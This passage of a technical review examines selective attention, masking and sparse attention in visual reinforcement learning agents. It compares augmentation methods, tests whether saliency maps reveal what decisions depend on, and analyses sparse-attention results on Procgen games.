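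One baseline in this experiment, TIA, does use masks. It splits the image into a task part and a distractor part, and its policy receives only the task part. TIA scored 274 and 47, but its lifting score varied too much over three runs for a firm comparison.

### Separating content from style

T2RD, a method from July by Wang and colleagues, uses an encoder that produces 200 numbers for each image. Half are trained to describe content and half to describe style, and the policy receives only the content half. This is selection in a loose sense, but the policy receives the same 100 of the 200 outputs for every image, and no network selects the relevant regions of the image.

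Three losses separate content from style. The first trains the model to give an image and its altered copy the same content. The second trains it to rebuild the clean image's features from the altered copy's content and the clean image's style. If the altered copy shows a forest behind the robot, any trace of the forest left in the content will make the rebuilt features wrong. The third trains the model to predict the content of the next clean image from the altered copy's content and the agent's action.

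Wang and colleagues add the last loss because content, such as the robot's shadow, can also be irrelevant. It's not obvious that the loss would remove a shadow, though, because a shadow follows the body and so is easy to predict. They also note that the approach can fail when style matters, as when a robot must recognise terrain by its texture.

T2RD trained in clean scenes with a mixture of random overlay and random convolution. It averaged 924 with strongly randomised colours, ahead of SVEA and SGQN. On video hard it averaged 703, below SGQN's 748. T2RD did better than SGQN at standing, spinning an object with a finger and swinging up a pole, but much worse at walking (444 against 739). It also beat SGQN on average in two robot-arm tasks, 24 to 17 at reaching and 157 to 31 at putting a peg in a box.

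### Changes that nobody included

Proponents of attention reply that augmentation covers only the variations someone thought to include. Hansen and Wang make a similar point about randomised training environments, noting that a narrow range of variations is unlikely to cover the test and that a wide one makes learning harder. SVEA's results with random convolution on videos, and with either alteration in new weather, are clear examples of augmentation's limited coverage. The usual benchmarks may also overstate how well random overlay generalises, because it blends pictures of natural scenes into the training images and the test then puts natural videos behind the robot.

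This argument has limits. VIGOR trained only with shifts and photographs, yet it ranked at or near the top for changes in lighting, body colour and camera position. Camera rotations remained difficult for it.

Learned selectors also depend on the variations in their training images. MaDi's mask barely helped until its training images included photographs, and SGQN trains its encoder with photographs too. Depth images and object detectors can reduce this dependence, but then someone has to choose an input that the changes at test time won't affect.

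### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison between selection and other methods should use agents with the same augmentation, about the same number of parameters and similar training returns. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of selection could come from more varied training images, a larger network or better learning of the training task.

Wang and colleagues came closest on augmentation. They retrained several methods on two tasks with T2RD's mixture of alterations, and also trained T2RD with overlay alone. These are the scores on video hard:

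| Method | Finger, overlay | Finger, mixture | Pole, overlay | Pole, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 335 | 650 | 393 | 592 |
| SGQN | 822 | 746 | 544 | 596 |
| T2RD | 464 | 833 | 519 | 725 |

SGQN leads in both tasks when the augmentation is overlay, but T2RD leads in both when it is the mixture. SGQN's advantage over SVEA also shrinks with the mixture, from 487 to 96 points in the finger task and from 151 to 4 in the pole task. More varied images may therefore provide much of the benefit of saliency-guided training.

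Two tasks are too few to be sure, and SVEA's score with the mixture varied widely between runs in the pole task. The comparison also doesn't control for the methods' training returns or network sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixture interferes with SGQN's saliency maps. If so, tuning SGQN's settings for the mixture might restore some of its lead.

The SGQN ablation matched architecture, augmentation and training score, and MaDi differs from SVEA by little more than a small mask network. Both comparisons show that selection can add to the benefit of random overlay, but not whether it would still help with a more varied mixture of training images or a better encoder.

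A full test would train one base agent with several kinds of augmentation and, for each kind, compare the plain agent with versions that add a selector, a feature-matching loss like SODA's, or random masks of the same size as the selector's. Extra channels could equalise the parameter counts. The most informative scores would come from changes the augmentation doesn't cover, such as videos after training with random convolution, because a selector should help most there. None of the studies of SGQN, MaDi, VIGOR, VIBES or T2RD includes this comparison.

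## Whether attention maps show what a decision depends on

Papers on selective attention often include a heat map in which the agent's attention falls on the ball, the road or the gripper. Sceptics argue that a map can highlight the right object while the decision depends on something else. Even an accurate map is weak evidence that the agent will cope with a new background. SGQN and SVEA, for example, had almost equally accurate saliency maps but very different returns on video hard.

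### Hints planted in the frame

The best evidence that maps show what a decision depends on comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the answer in advance. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) added "hint pixels" to the top of the frames in three Atari games to mark the action an expert agent would most probably take. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's actions from these frames. A control group learned from frames with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. All the agents reached at least human-level scores, and nobody could tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

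The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Only 35.5% chose the control agent from the plain videos, but 58.1% did after seeing the maps.

These maps come from blurring rather than gradients. For each pixel (i, j) on a coarse grid, the method blurs a small area around it, runs the altered frame through the agent and compares the outputs:

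S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π_u gives the scores that a softmax turns into action probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the scores of two actions from (3, 1) to (2, 2), the saliency is ½(1 + 1) = 1.

A high saliency value doesn't always mean a different action. If the scores for two actions change from (5, 1) to (3, −1), the saliency is 4, but the probabilities stay the same because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If they change from (1.1, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.1), the saliency is only 0.01, but the agent now prefers the other action.

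Blurring also can't reveal that an agent relies on a plain background. Blurring a black area leaves it unchanged, so an empty part of a Pong screen has a saliency of zero, however the agent would react if a video appeared there. This seriously limits the method's use for predicting how an agent will cope with new backgrounds.

Greydanus and colleagues also interpreted maps in cases where they had not planted an answer. The map for their Pong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited the game's predictability. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the ball's path.

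### From pictures to testable claims

Untested interpretations of saliency maps were common. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on these maps. Forty of them explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still refers readers to this paper for a detailed analysis of saliency maps.

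Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". A popular claim about Breakout becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it aiming the ball there". If that is true, moving the tunnel sideways should move the saliency with it.

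"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests claims, based on saliency maps, about what an agent's decisions depend on. It uses ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. The edited game then draws a normal frame, whereas adding a blur or a grey square produces a picture the game could never show. The paper covers three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

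In Breakout, shifting the bricks to the left weakened the saliency around the tunnel, and shifting them to the right strengthened it. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, also changed the pattern. The original map therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and was poor evidence that the agent had a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

The second test used Amidar, in which the player walks along a grid of paths and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number, in four ways, and compared the resulting changes in reward and in the display's saliency:

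| Displayed score | Correlation between the two changes |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.12 |

All four changes lowered the reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the display changed over time in nearly the same way as in the normal game. The strongest correlation, for maps based on masking objects, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation (0.274²). According to the paper's text, all but one of these correlations are insignificant. The p-values in its appendix contradict this, but the correlations are weak either way.

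The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the display here, since changing the display changed how the agent played. They did not show how the agent used the number, or which changes would do the most harm.

The third claim was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies. Enemies close to the player looked more salient on the maps. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and regressed each enemy's saliency on its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and repeated the analysis. The table gives the range of correlations for the five enemies. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient.

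| Kind of map | Recorded frames | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 |

In the recorded frames, the blur maps show a weak but consistent relation between distance and saliency for all five enemies, so Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that the two are unrelated is too strong for those frames. The relation mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance itself was probably not the cause.

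The tunnel and enemy tests measured saliency, not the agent's actions. An agent could dodge nearby enemies even if their saliency didn't rise as they approached. The tests therefore undermine the maps as evidence for the claims, but they don't prove the claims false.

### Human gaze and an unfamiliar enemy

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), compares agents' maps with where people look. It computes the maps for PPO agents on six Atari games, using the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. A network trained on eye-tracking data from expert players predicts where a person would look in each frame.

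The attention maps of agents from different training runs were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92. Their correlation with human attention was much lower, but it rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. The agents' scores rose along with it. Both would probably rise as an agent learns, so this doesn't show that looking where humans look caused the better play.

An agent can make a bad decision even when its attention map resembles human attention. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps matched human attention better in frames from just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary frames. In one example, the Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted the approaching ghost, but the agent still ran into it.

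Guo and colleagues also tested the maps on situations the agents had never reached. They took 100 late-game frames per game from expert players whose scores were already above the agents' best, leaving out Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly. In Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the late game has more and faster objects but no new kinds, the maps became more similar to human attention. In Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity dropped significantly. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, people attended to a new enemy on the left, but the agent's map highlighted a familiar ladder and not the enemy.

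A missing highlight is informative here because it means that blurring the enemy barely changed the agent's output. It also reveals a problem for selective attention, since an agent should ignore an unfamiliar distractor but can die if it ignores an unfamiliar enemy, and the training images contain nothing to distinguish the two. Guo and colleagues analysed only still frames, so they did not measure how the agents would have played after those frames.

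### A ball worth nothing

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) combines attention maps with tests of behaviour. Its main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. Adding up the values assigned to an object's pixels gives that object's share of the agent's attention.

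One experiment used three versions of Pong. The first had a single ball, the second added a ball that earned no reward, and in the third both balls earned rewards. Agents trained on the second version paid most attention to the ball that earned rewards, but they never stopped attending to the other.

*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) describes a test of whether this attention affected behaviour. In each of 100 trials, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment but further apart than the length of its paddle, so it can hit only one. In the 2025 experiments, 20 agents per version took the test and mostly hit the ball that had received more attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball still went for it some of the time, as expected from their attention maps.

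The agents may partly have confused the two balls. One is white and the other yellow, but the agents received greyscale images, and the standard conversion gives the balls similar brightnesses of 236 and about 226. The maps would then correctly show a problem in perception rather than a mistaken goal.

Beylier and colleagues tested transfer more directly by recolouring parts of the Breakout screen. Near the end of training, DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO and another actor-critic method, A2C. When the bricks were recoloured, DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward, while PPO and A2C scored about the same as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the four methods. DQN agents that trained with a smaller store of past experience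 paid less attention to the bricks and performed better with the new colours.

Attention maps can therefore help predict which changes will harm an agent, but Beylier and colleagues caution that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature. The measured share of attention on objects also depends on the method. In their versions of Pong, relevance propagation assigned most attention to objects, whereas the gradient and blur methods assigned more than 60% to the background.

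### What a hard bottleneck guarantees

A hard bottleneck supports a stronger conclusion about what a decision depends on than an attention map does. If the policy receives only the pixels inside a mask, changes outside the mask cannot affect the action unless they change the mask. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for every image, including unfamiliar ones.

The guarantee depends on where the masking takes place. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, distinguish late masking, which applies to features, from early masking, which applies to the input. In simplified form, with encoder h, mask M and output network g, they are

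late: g(h(x) ⊙ M(x))

early: g(h(x ⊙ M(x)))

Late masking is applied after the encoder has already mixed information from different places. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues have four convolutional layers, each with a 3 × 3 window that moves in steps of 2. Each position depends on a square of the input 7 pixels wide in the second layer, 15 in the third and 31 in the fourth. In a frame only 80 pixels wide, a fourth-layer feature centred on the ball can therefore also contain information about a paddle 15 pixels away. In a network with self-attention, every position can receive information from the whole image after a single layer.

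In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing in large pretrained image models. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of a bird's beak, from the features of a single part of the body or face. They then compared accuracy for the correct part with accuracy for the wrong parts. For one model, DINOv3, the correct part's advantage on photographs of faces was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking, on a scale from 0 to 1. On birds, it was 0.019 and 0.070 respectively. A heat map centred on the beak may therefore highlight features that also describe the wings.

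The problem may get worse with depth. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that in an image classifier's deeper layers, removing the features at a visual cue's original location can have no effect on the prediction, even though removing a wider region still does. Neither study tested reinforcement learning agents, whose encoders are usually smaller, but the mechanism is the same.

Even when masking happens early, the masked-out parts of the image can affect the decision, because the selector usually sees the whole image and the shape of the mask can carry information, as the positions of AttentionAgent's noise patches did. Horsch and colleagues limit this influence by computing each mask value in the first attention layer from only two positions, although a convolutional encoder has already mixed nearby pixels before that layer.

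In the 2025 study by Aniraj and colleagues, replacing backgrounds typical of the object with random ones lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 87.1%, and the early-masking model's from 93.5% to 91.1%. Early masking reduced the loss in accuracy by more than half but didn't eliminate it.

A hard mask also doesn't show which of the remaining pixels affect the decision. If it keeps both the ball and the opponent's paddle, the policy's action may still not depend on the ball.

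### Changing one region at a time

To determine what a particular agent relies on, researchers should change one region of the image, hold everything else fixed, including the agent's starting memory, and measure how the action differs from the one it takes with the original image. If the policy samples its actions at random, they should compare the action probabilities, because single actions can differ by chance.

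Suppose a Pong agent decides what height u to move its paddle to. The ball is at height b and the opponent's paddle at height p, and in training the two are always equal. The encoder has mixed the objects, so the feature at the ball's position is 0.2b + 0.8p, while the feature at the opponent's position is p. An attention layer puts a weight of 0.9 on the ball's position and 0.1 on the opponent's. The output is

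u = 0.9(0.2b + 0.8p) + 0.1p = 0.18b + 0.82p

The attention map puts 90% of the weight on the ball, but the test gives a different answer:

| Frame | Ball | Opponent | Agent moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the ball moved | 70 | 50 | 53.6 |
| Only the opponent moved | 50 | 70 | 66.4 |

The agent mostly follows the opponent, like the Pong agents that failed when the opponent froze. If its paddle extends 8 pixels above and below its centre, the agent misses when the moved ball passes more than 8 pixels from that centre. Neither its training score nor its attention map would have predicted this failure.

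A blur map is a limited version of the same test, because it also changes a region and measures the output. Blurring an object shows what happens when the agent sees it less clearly, while moving the object shows whether the agent responds to its position. Researchers have to replace a plain background to find out whether an agent depends on it, and they have to put an enemy in a new place to find out whether the agent responds to it there, as Mott and colleagues did with the fish in Seaquest.

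The change should also produce an image that could occur in the game. Erasing the opponent's paddle might disturb the agent just because it has never seen Pong without one. Moving the paddle to another familiar height avoids this, provided it doesn't also cover the ball. The test needs many frames, because an agent may use the ball when the ball is close and the opponent when the ball is far away.

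Changing one region at a time can still miss a cue if another cue leads to the same action. Suppose an agent moves up whenever either the ball or the opponent is above it. If both are above, moving just one of them below the agent doesn't change its action. Only moving both below it reveals that the agent was using them.

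## Whether selection works on images it has not seen

A selector that picks the right regions in every training image can still pick the wrong ones in a new image, as AttentionAgent did when noise replaced the grass. Horsch and colleagues consider this the central weakness of masking, because a wrong mask gives the policy an input unlike any in its training.

Even a low error rate per patch can make most masks wrong. Suppose a mask network classifies each of 64 patches as keep or discard, and its errors are independent. If it is right 99% of the time, the whole mask is correct in 53% of images, but at 95% this falls to 4%. A policy can tolerate some wrong patches, but it is not trained to do so if the mask makes no errors during training.

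Horsch and colleagues limit how much of the image each masking decision can depend on, rather than trying to train a better mask on more varied images.

### Binary masks for pairs of patches

Their agent first uses a convolutional encoder to turn the screen into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens, each with a code for its position. Self-attention layers then pass information between the tokens, as in the agent of Zambaldi and colleagues. An 8 × 8 grid, for example, has 64 tokens, so each layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, including each token's link to itself.

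A masking function opens or closes each link using only the two tokens that the link connects. An open link keeps its attention weight, and a closed link's weight is set to zero.

The technique comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a world model that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. SPARTAN takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, turns it into a probability, and uses that probability to draw a 1, which opens the link between the tokens, or a 0, which closes it. A dot product of 2 opens the link 88% of the time, and −2 opens it 12% of the time. Gradients can't pass through random draws, so training uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax.

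Ordinary softmax attention can't give any item a weight of exactly zero, and this becomes a bigger problem as the number of items, n, grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on every item must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. If one item scores 3 and the rest score 0, its weight is 57% among 16 items, 24% among 64 and 7% among 256. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention functions with exact zeros can avoid this in long sequences. A game screen has a fixed number of patches, so the theorem matters more for agents that attend to a varying list of objects. But a busy new background could have a similar effect by raising the scores of many patches at once.

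### Counting the open paths

Closing a link in one layer isn't enough to cut off a token, because its information can take a detour through another token. SPARTAN therefore counts all the paths through the network. For two layers, the number of paths between each pair of tokens is an entry in the matrix

(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

A₁ and A₂ contain a 1 for every open link in the first and second layers. The identity matrix I is there because each layer also adds a token's old features to its new ones, so a token always has a path to itself.

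Suppose there are three tokens, for the agent, an enemy and a wall. In the first layer, the only open link passes information from the wall to the enemy. In the second, the only open link passes information from the enemy to the agent. The path counts are:

| Paths to | From agent | From enemy | From wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enemy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's token can depend on the wall even though neither layer links them directly. The network has 6 of the 48 paths that would exist with every link open, or 12.5%. Closing the first-layer link removes two of the 6, the path from the wall to the enemy and the indirect path from the wall to the agent, which lowers the share to 8.3%.

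Horsch and colleagues add a loss that holds the share of open paths to a target α, which they set to 0.05 in their main experiments. At α = 1, the agent should behave like one with ordinary dense attention. PPO's usual loss determines which paths stay open, because closing a useful one lowers the return.

They don't know the ideal α or how to find it efficiently. SPARTAN avoids choosing α by setting a target for its prediction error, equal to the error of a fully connected model, and closes links only while it meets that target. A reinforcement learning agent has no equally obvious target, since nobody knows in advance what return a fully connected agent should reach.

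### Why pairs may carry over

A new screen is usually a new arrangement of familiar patches. With ten kinds of patch, an 8 × 8 grid can show 10⁶⁴ different screens, so a mask network that takes in the whole screen will almost never receive the same input twice. But a function of two patches and their positions has only 10 × 10 × 64 × 64 = 409,600 possible inputs, and every screen supplies 4,096 of them. After training on 200 levels, this function may have been given nearly every pair that a new level contains.

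A function of two patches can't implement the rule "keep the nearest enemy", because that requires comparing several enemies. Later layers can implement it, since their tokens already contain information from other places in the image, but their masks may therefore depend on much of the image. Horsch and colleagues rely on sparsity in the earlier layers to prevent this.

The argument also assumes that the patches resemble those seen in training. A video playing in the background would produce new tokens, and the decision for a pair that contains one is not guaranteed to be right. Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fairly localised and separate features and may not suit tasks with global or entangled ones.

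### Results on ten Procgen games

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games for 25 million steps, then tested them on 100 unseen levels. They compared sparse attention with three other agents that used the same encoder and PPO settings: an ordinary convolutional agent, an agent with dense attention, and a dense-attention agent with a mask on its input pixels, like MaDi's. The test returns are averages over ten training runs:

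| Game | Convolutional | Dense attention | Dense + input mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| FruitBot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
| StarPilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
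| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |

Sparse attention beat dense attention in all ten games. In BigFish, Dodgeball, Heist, StarPilot and Chaser, the lead was more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Climber and Maze, the lead was less than twice its standard error.

The input mask raised the average return in only four of the ten games, and its effect was smaller than two standard errors in all ten. This fits the claim that whole-image masks generalise poorly. But MaDi's mask barely helped until its training images included blended photographs, so a mask trained only on 200 game levels may need more varied training images.

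Sparse attention uses binary masks in every layer, computes them from pairs and explicitly limits open paths, while the input mask is applied once, to the pixels. Horsch and colleagues did not test an agent that kept the binary masks and the limit on paths but computed each mask from the whole image. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from using pairs.

### Better learning or better transfer

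The returns on the training levels suggest another explanation for the gains. Sparse attention also learned the training levels better than dense attention in nine of the ten games:

| Game | Dense, training | Dense, gap | Sparse, training | Sparse, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 14.42 | 3.10 | 26.51 | 4.90 |
| FruitBot | 31.45 | 1.38 | 32.49 | 1.75 |
| CoinRun | 9.68 | 1.26 | 9.51 | 0.67 |
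| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 1.48 | 13.24 | 2.29 |
| Heist | 6.46 | 3.84 | 8.36 | 4.24 |
| StarPilot | 37.27 | 0.58 | 48.61 | 2.23 |
| Climber | 7.69 | 1.98 | 9.19 | 2.43 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 0.90 | 9.77 | 4.36 |
| Chaser | 3.19 | 0.48 | 9.33 | 0.60 |
| Leaper | 9.74 | 0.86 | 9.75 | 0.64 |

Sparse attention has higher test returns, but its generalisation gap is wider in eight games, so part of the gain comes from better learning instead of better transfer.

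How much of sparse attention's lead in Dodgeball comes from better learning, and how much from better transfer, depends on how one measures the drop in return on new levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) lists a trivial score for each Procgen game, roughly what an agent gets without any skill, which is 1.5 for Dodgeball. Of the training return above that score, dense attention keeps 61% on new levels and sparse attention keeps 80%. If sparse attention had kept only 61%, it would have scored about 8.7 instead of 10.95. By this measure, about two thirds of its 7.1-point lead comes from better learning and one third from better transfer. If an agent instead lost the same number of points whatever its training score, better learning would explain the whole lead.

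The clearest evidence of better transfer comes from CoinRun and Leaper, where the two agents did about equally well in training. On new levels, the agent with sparse attention scored 0.42 higher in CoinRun and 0.23 higher in Leaper. These gains are small, and Horsch and colleagues list both games among those that "do not seem to benefit from sparsity", but they are the only gains in the table that better training performance can't explain.

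Sparse attention also seems to speed up learning outside reinforcement learning. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of attention on eight tasks with structured sequences. Models that attended only to the highest-scoring items for each query learned faster than models with full attention, and generalised as well or better to new examples of the same kind. Fixed sparse patterns, such as attending only to neighbours, did not have these benefits.

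Their explanation concerns the range of the scores that enter the softmax. If the scores are 6, 5, 1 and 0, the range is 6, but keeping only the top two reduces it to 1. They show that a smaller range makes the softmax less sensitive to changes in its input, which gives better guarantees for how quickly and stably gradient descent learns. Horsch and colleagues' masks are learned and don't simply keep the top scores, so the theory doesn't cover them directly, but it does make their higher training returns less surprising.

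### An uneven baseline

The convolutional agent is an unreliable baseline. It did well in Chaser and StarPilot, but in Leaper it scored only 4.11 even on the training levels. Horsch and colleagues note that tuning the settings for each game could narrow the gap between the convolutional and attention agents. They regard the strong results without such tuning as a sign of robustness, but shared settings can happen to suit one architecture better than another.

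Published results with the same number of training levels and steps give some context. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports test returns for PPO and for IDAAC, a method that uses separate networks for the policy and the value function:

| Game | PPO, Horsch and colleagues | PPO, 2021 | IDAAC | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 42.6 | 24.9 | 37.0 | 46.4 |
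| Chaser | 6.1 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Leaper | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| Climber | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Maze | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

Two versions of PPO differ by 18 points in StarPilot, so small differences between papers mean little. The difference in Dodgeball is large, however. The best of the seven methods in the 2021 comparison scored 4.2, well under half of sparse attention's score. Sparse attention beat IDAAC in seven of the ten games.

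An agent can also reach such scores without a selector. EDE, from *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has none and instead explores more during training. It scored 22.1 in BigFish and 49.6 in StarPilot, slightly above sparse attention in both games.

IDAAC's design also suggests why selectors may keep the wrong parts of an image. In the Procgen game Ninja, two levels can start with the same situation in front of different backgrounds. The best action is the same in both, but if one level is much shorter, the expected return differs, and only the background shows which level it is. The background therefore helps the critic predict the return even though the policy doesn't need it, and a selector shared by both may learn to keep it.

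No other group appears to have replicated the Procgen experiments. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) reuses SPARTAN's path penalty, but to find which parameters of a physical system affect which of its parts. SPARTAN itself provides some independent support for the technique. When Lei and colleagues removed irrelevant vehicles from recorded traffic scenes, a standard transformer's error changed by 33% and SPARTAN's by less than 22%. In two simulated environments, they compared each model's links with the true causes of each object's motion. SPARTAN got one or two links wrong per scene, compared with about six for a standard transformer, although their predictions were about equally accurate. But these models received ready-made objects, or vehicle tracks and map lines, rather than pixels, so the tests don't show whether the masks work on unfamiliar images.

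### How sparse decisions are

Horsch and colleagues also varied α to test whether good decisions depend on only a small part of the image. They expected sparsity to help up to a point, beyond which the masks would remove necessary information and the return would fall. They chose Dodgeball, a reactive game, and Maze as opposite cases.

In Dodgeball, every level of sparsity that was tried improved the test return. In Maze, sparsity made much less difference. A wide range of α values worked well in all ten games, so α doesn't need to be chosen precisely.

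Attention maps for a few Dodgeball frames are consistent with this. On a training level, dense attention highlighted the agent, the enemies and parts of the level's structure, while sparse attention highlighted only the agent's surroundings. On a new level, the input mask let through regions with no apparent meaning, but sparse attention still highlighted the area in front of the agent.

However, α limits the number of paths, not the number of patches. With 64 tokens and two layers, there are 270,400 possible paths when counted as in SPARTAN, so a 5% limit allows 13,520. A single token can gather information from all 64 patches in one layer, and if every other link is closed, the network uses only 128 paths. An agent could therefore stay far below the limit and still use the whole image. The experiment shows that the agent needs few connections between patches, but it doesn't show that the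 agent needs few patches.

The attention maps don't settle this either, because the features at one position can describe other parts of the image. Sparse attention doesn't seem to fix this. Meister, Lazov and colleagues found in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that features in text classifiers are only weakly related to the input at the same position, even when attention is sparse.

In Maze, an agent with 5% of the paths scored 9.77 out of 10 in training, which is surprising if solving a maze requires most of the image. Perhaps 5% is enough to convey the whole maze, or the agent may have recognised each training maze from a few cues and memorised the route. Its test return of 5.41, barely above the trivial score of 5, supports the second explanation.

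Zisselman and colleagues showed that an agent can memorise its training mazes while seeing almost nothing. They gave the agent a memory and hid the walls and the goal, so that it saw only its own position. It could still find the walls by bumping into them and work out from its movements which maze it was in. The agent learned to solve 85% of 128 training mazes, but in new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

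Giving an agent less information does not always reduce overfitting. Hiding nearly everything removed the information that a general solution needs along with all the irrelevant detail, and the agent overfitted severely. The same can presumably happen with a learned mask if the limit is too strict.

Their own remedy for such games is to make the agent explore when it is unsure. They train ten agents to earn reward and another to visit as many different places as possible. In a new maze, the combined agent takes an action if at least six of the ten agree on it, and otherwise explores for a few steps. It scored 8.2 in Maze, where PPO scored 5.6, and 7.4 in Heist, where sparse attention scored 4.12. The extra agents require much more training experience, but no selector has come close to these scores in either game.

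*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (2023) gives a more direct estimate of how much of the screen an agent needs to play Atari games. Its agent sees a sharp 50 × 50 window on an 84 × 84 screen, or 35% of the pixels. It sees the rest at low resolution, as a 20 × 20 image. The agent learns where to place the window and remembers what it saw in the last few steps. After a million steps, it beat an agent with the full view in 13 of 26 games.

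In about half the games, agents that saw a third of the screen in full detail and the rest blurred matched or beat the full-view agent early in training. Without the blurred surroundings, the agent learned more slowly and was still behind the full-view agent after five million steps. These agents played the games they had trained on, so the result concerns how much detail they need to make decisions, not how well they transfer.

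### Selectors that depend less on the image

A selector that depends less on the image has fewer ways to go wrong on a new one. At the extreme, *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) trains one mask for all states, using only the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The mask made learning more efficient on 12 control tasks and learned to remove distracting variables.

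Such a mask never changes, so it selects the same inputs in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. But each input in these tasks is a separate variable with a fixed meaning, unlike a pixel in an image, which may show an enemy at one moment and the sky at the next.

Other designs let the mask change with the scene but restrict what can influence it. Pham and colleagues compute it from depth, which stays the same when colours change. Sun and colleagues train the critic to keep its saliency maps similar when the background changes. *SiT* (2024) builds symmetries of the image, such as rotation, into the attention layer. This makes the agent robust to those changes, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to a new background, which isn't a symmetry.

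A person can also write the selection rule. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), the program crops the screen to a small area around the player's character and rotates the picture so the character always faces up. The rule works on any level as long as the program has the character's position and direction. Agents with this view did much better on unseen levels of simple two-dimensional games, even after training on only five levels. The crop hides anything far away, so it suits games where most interactions are local.

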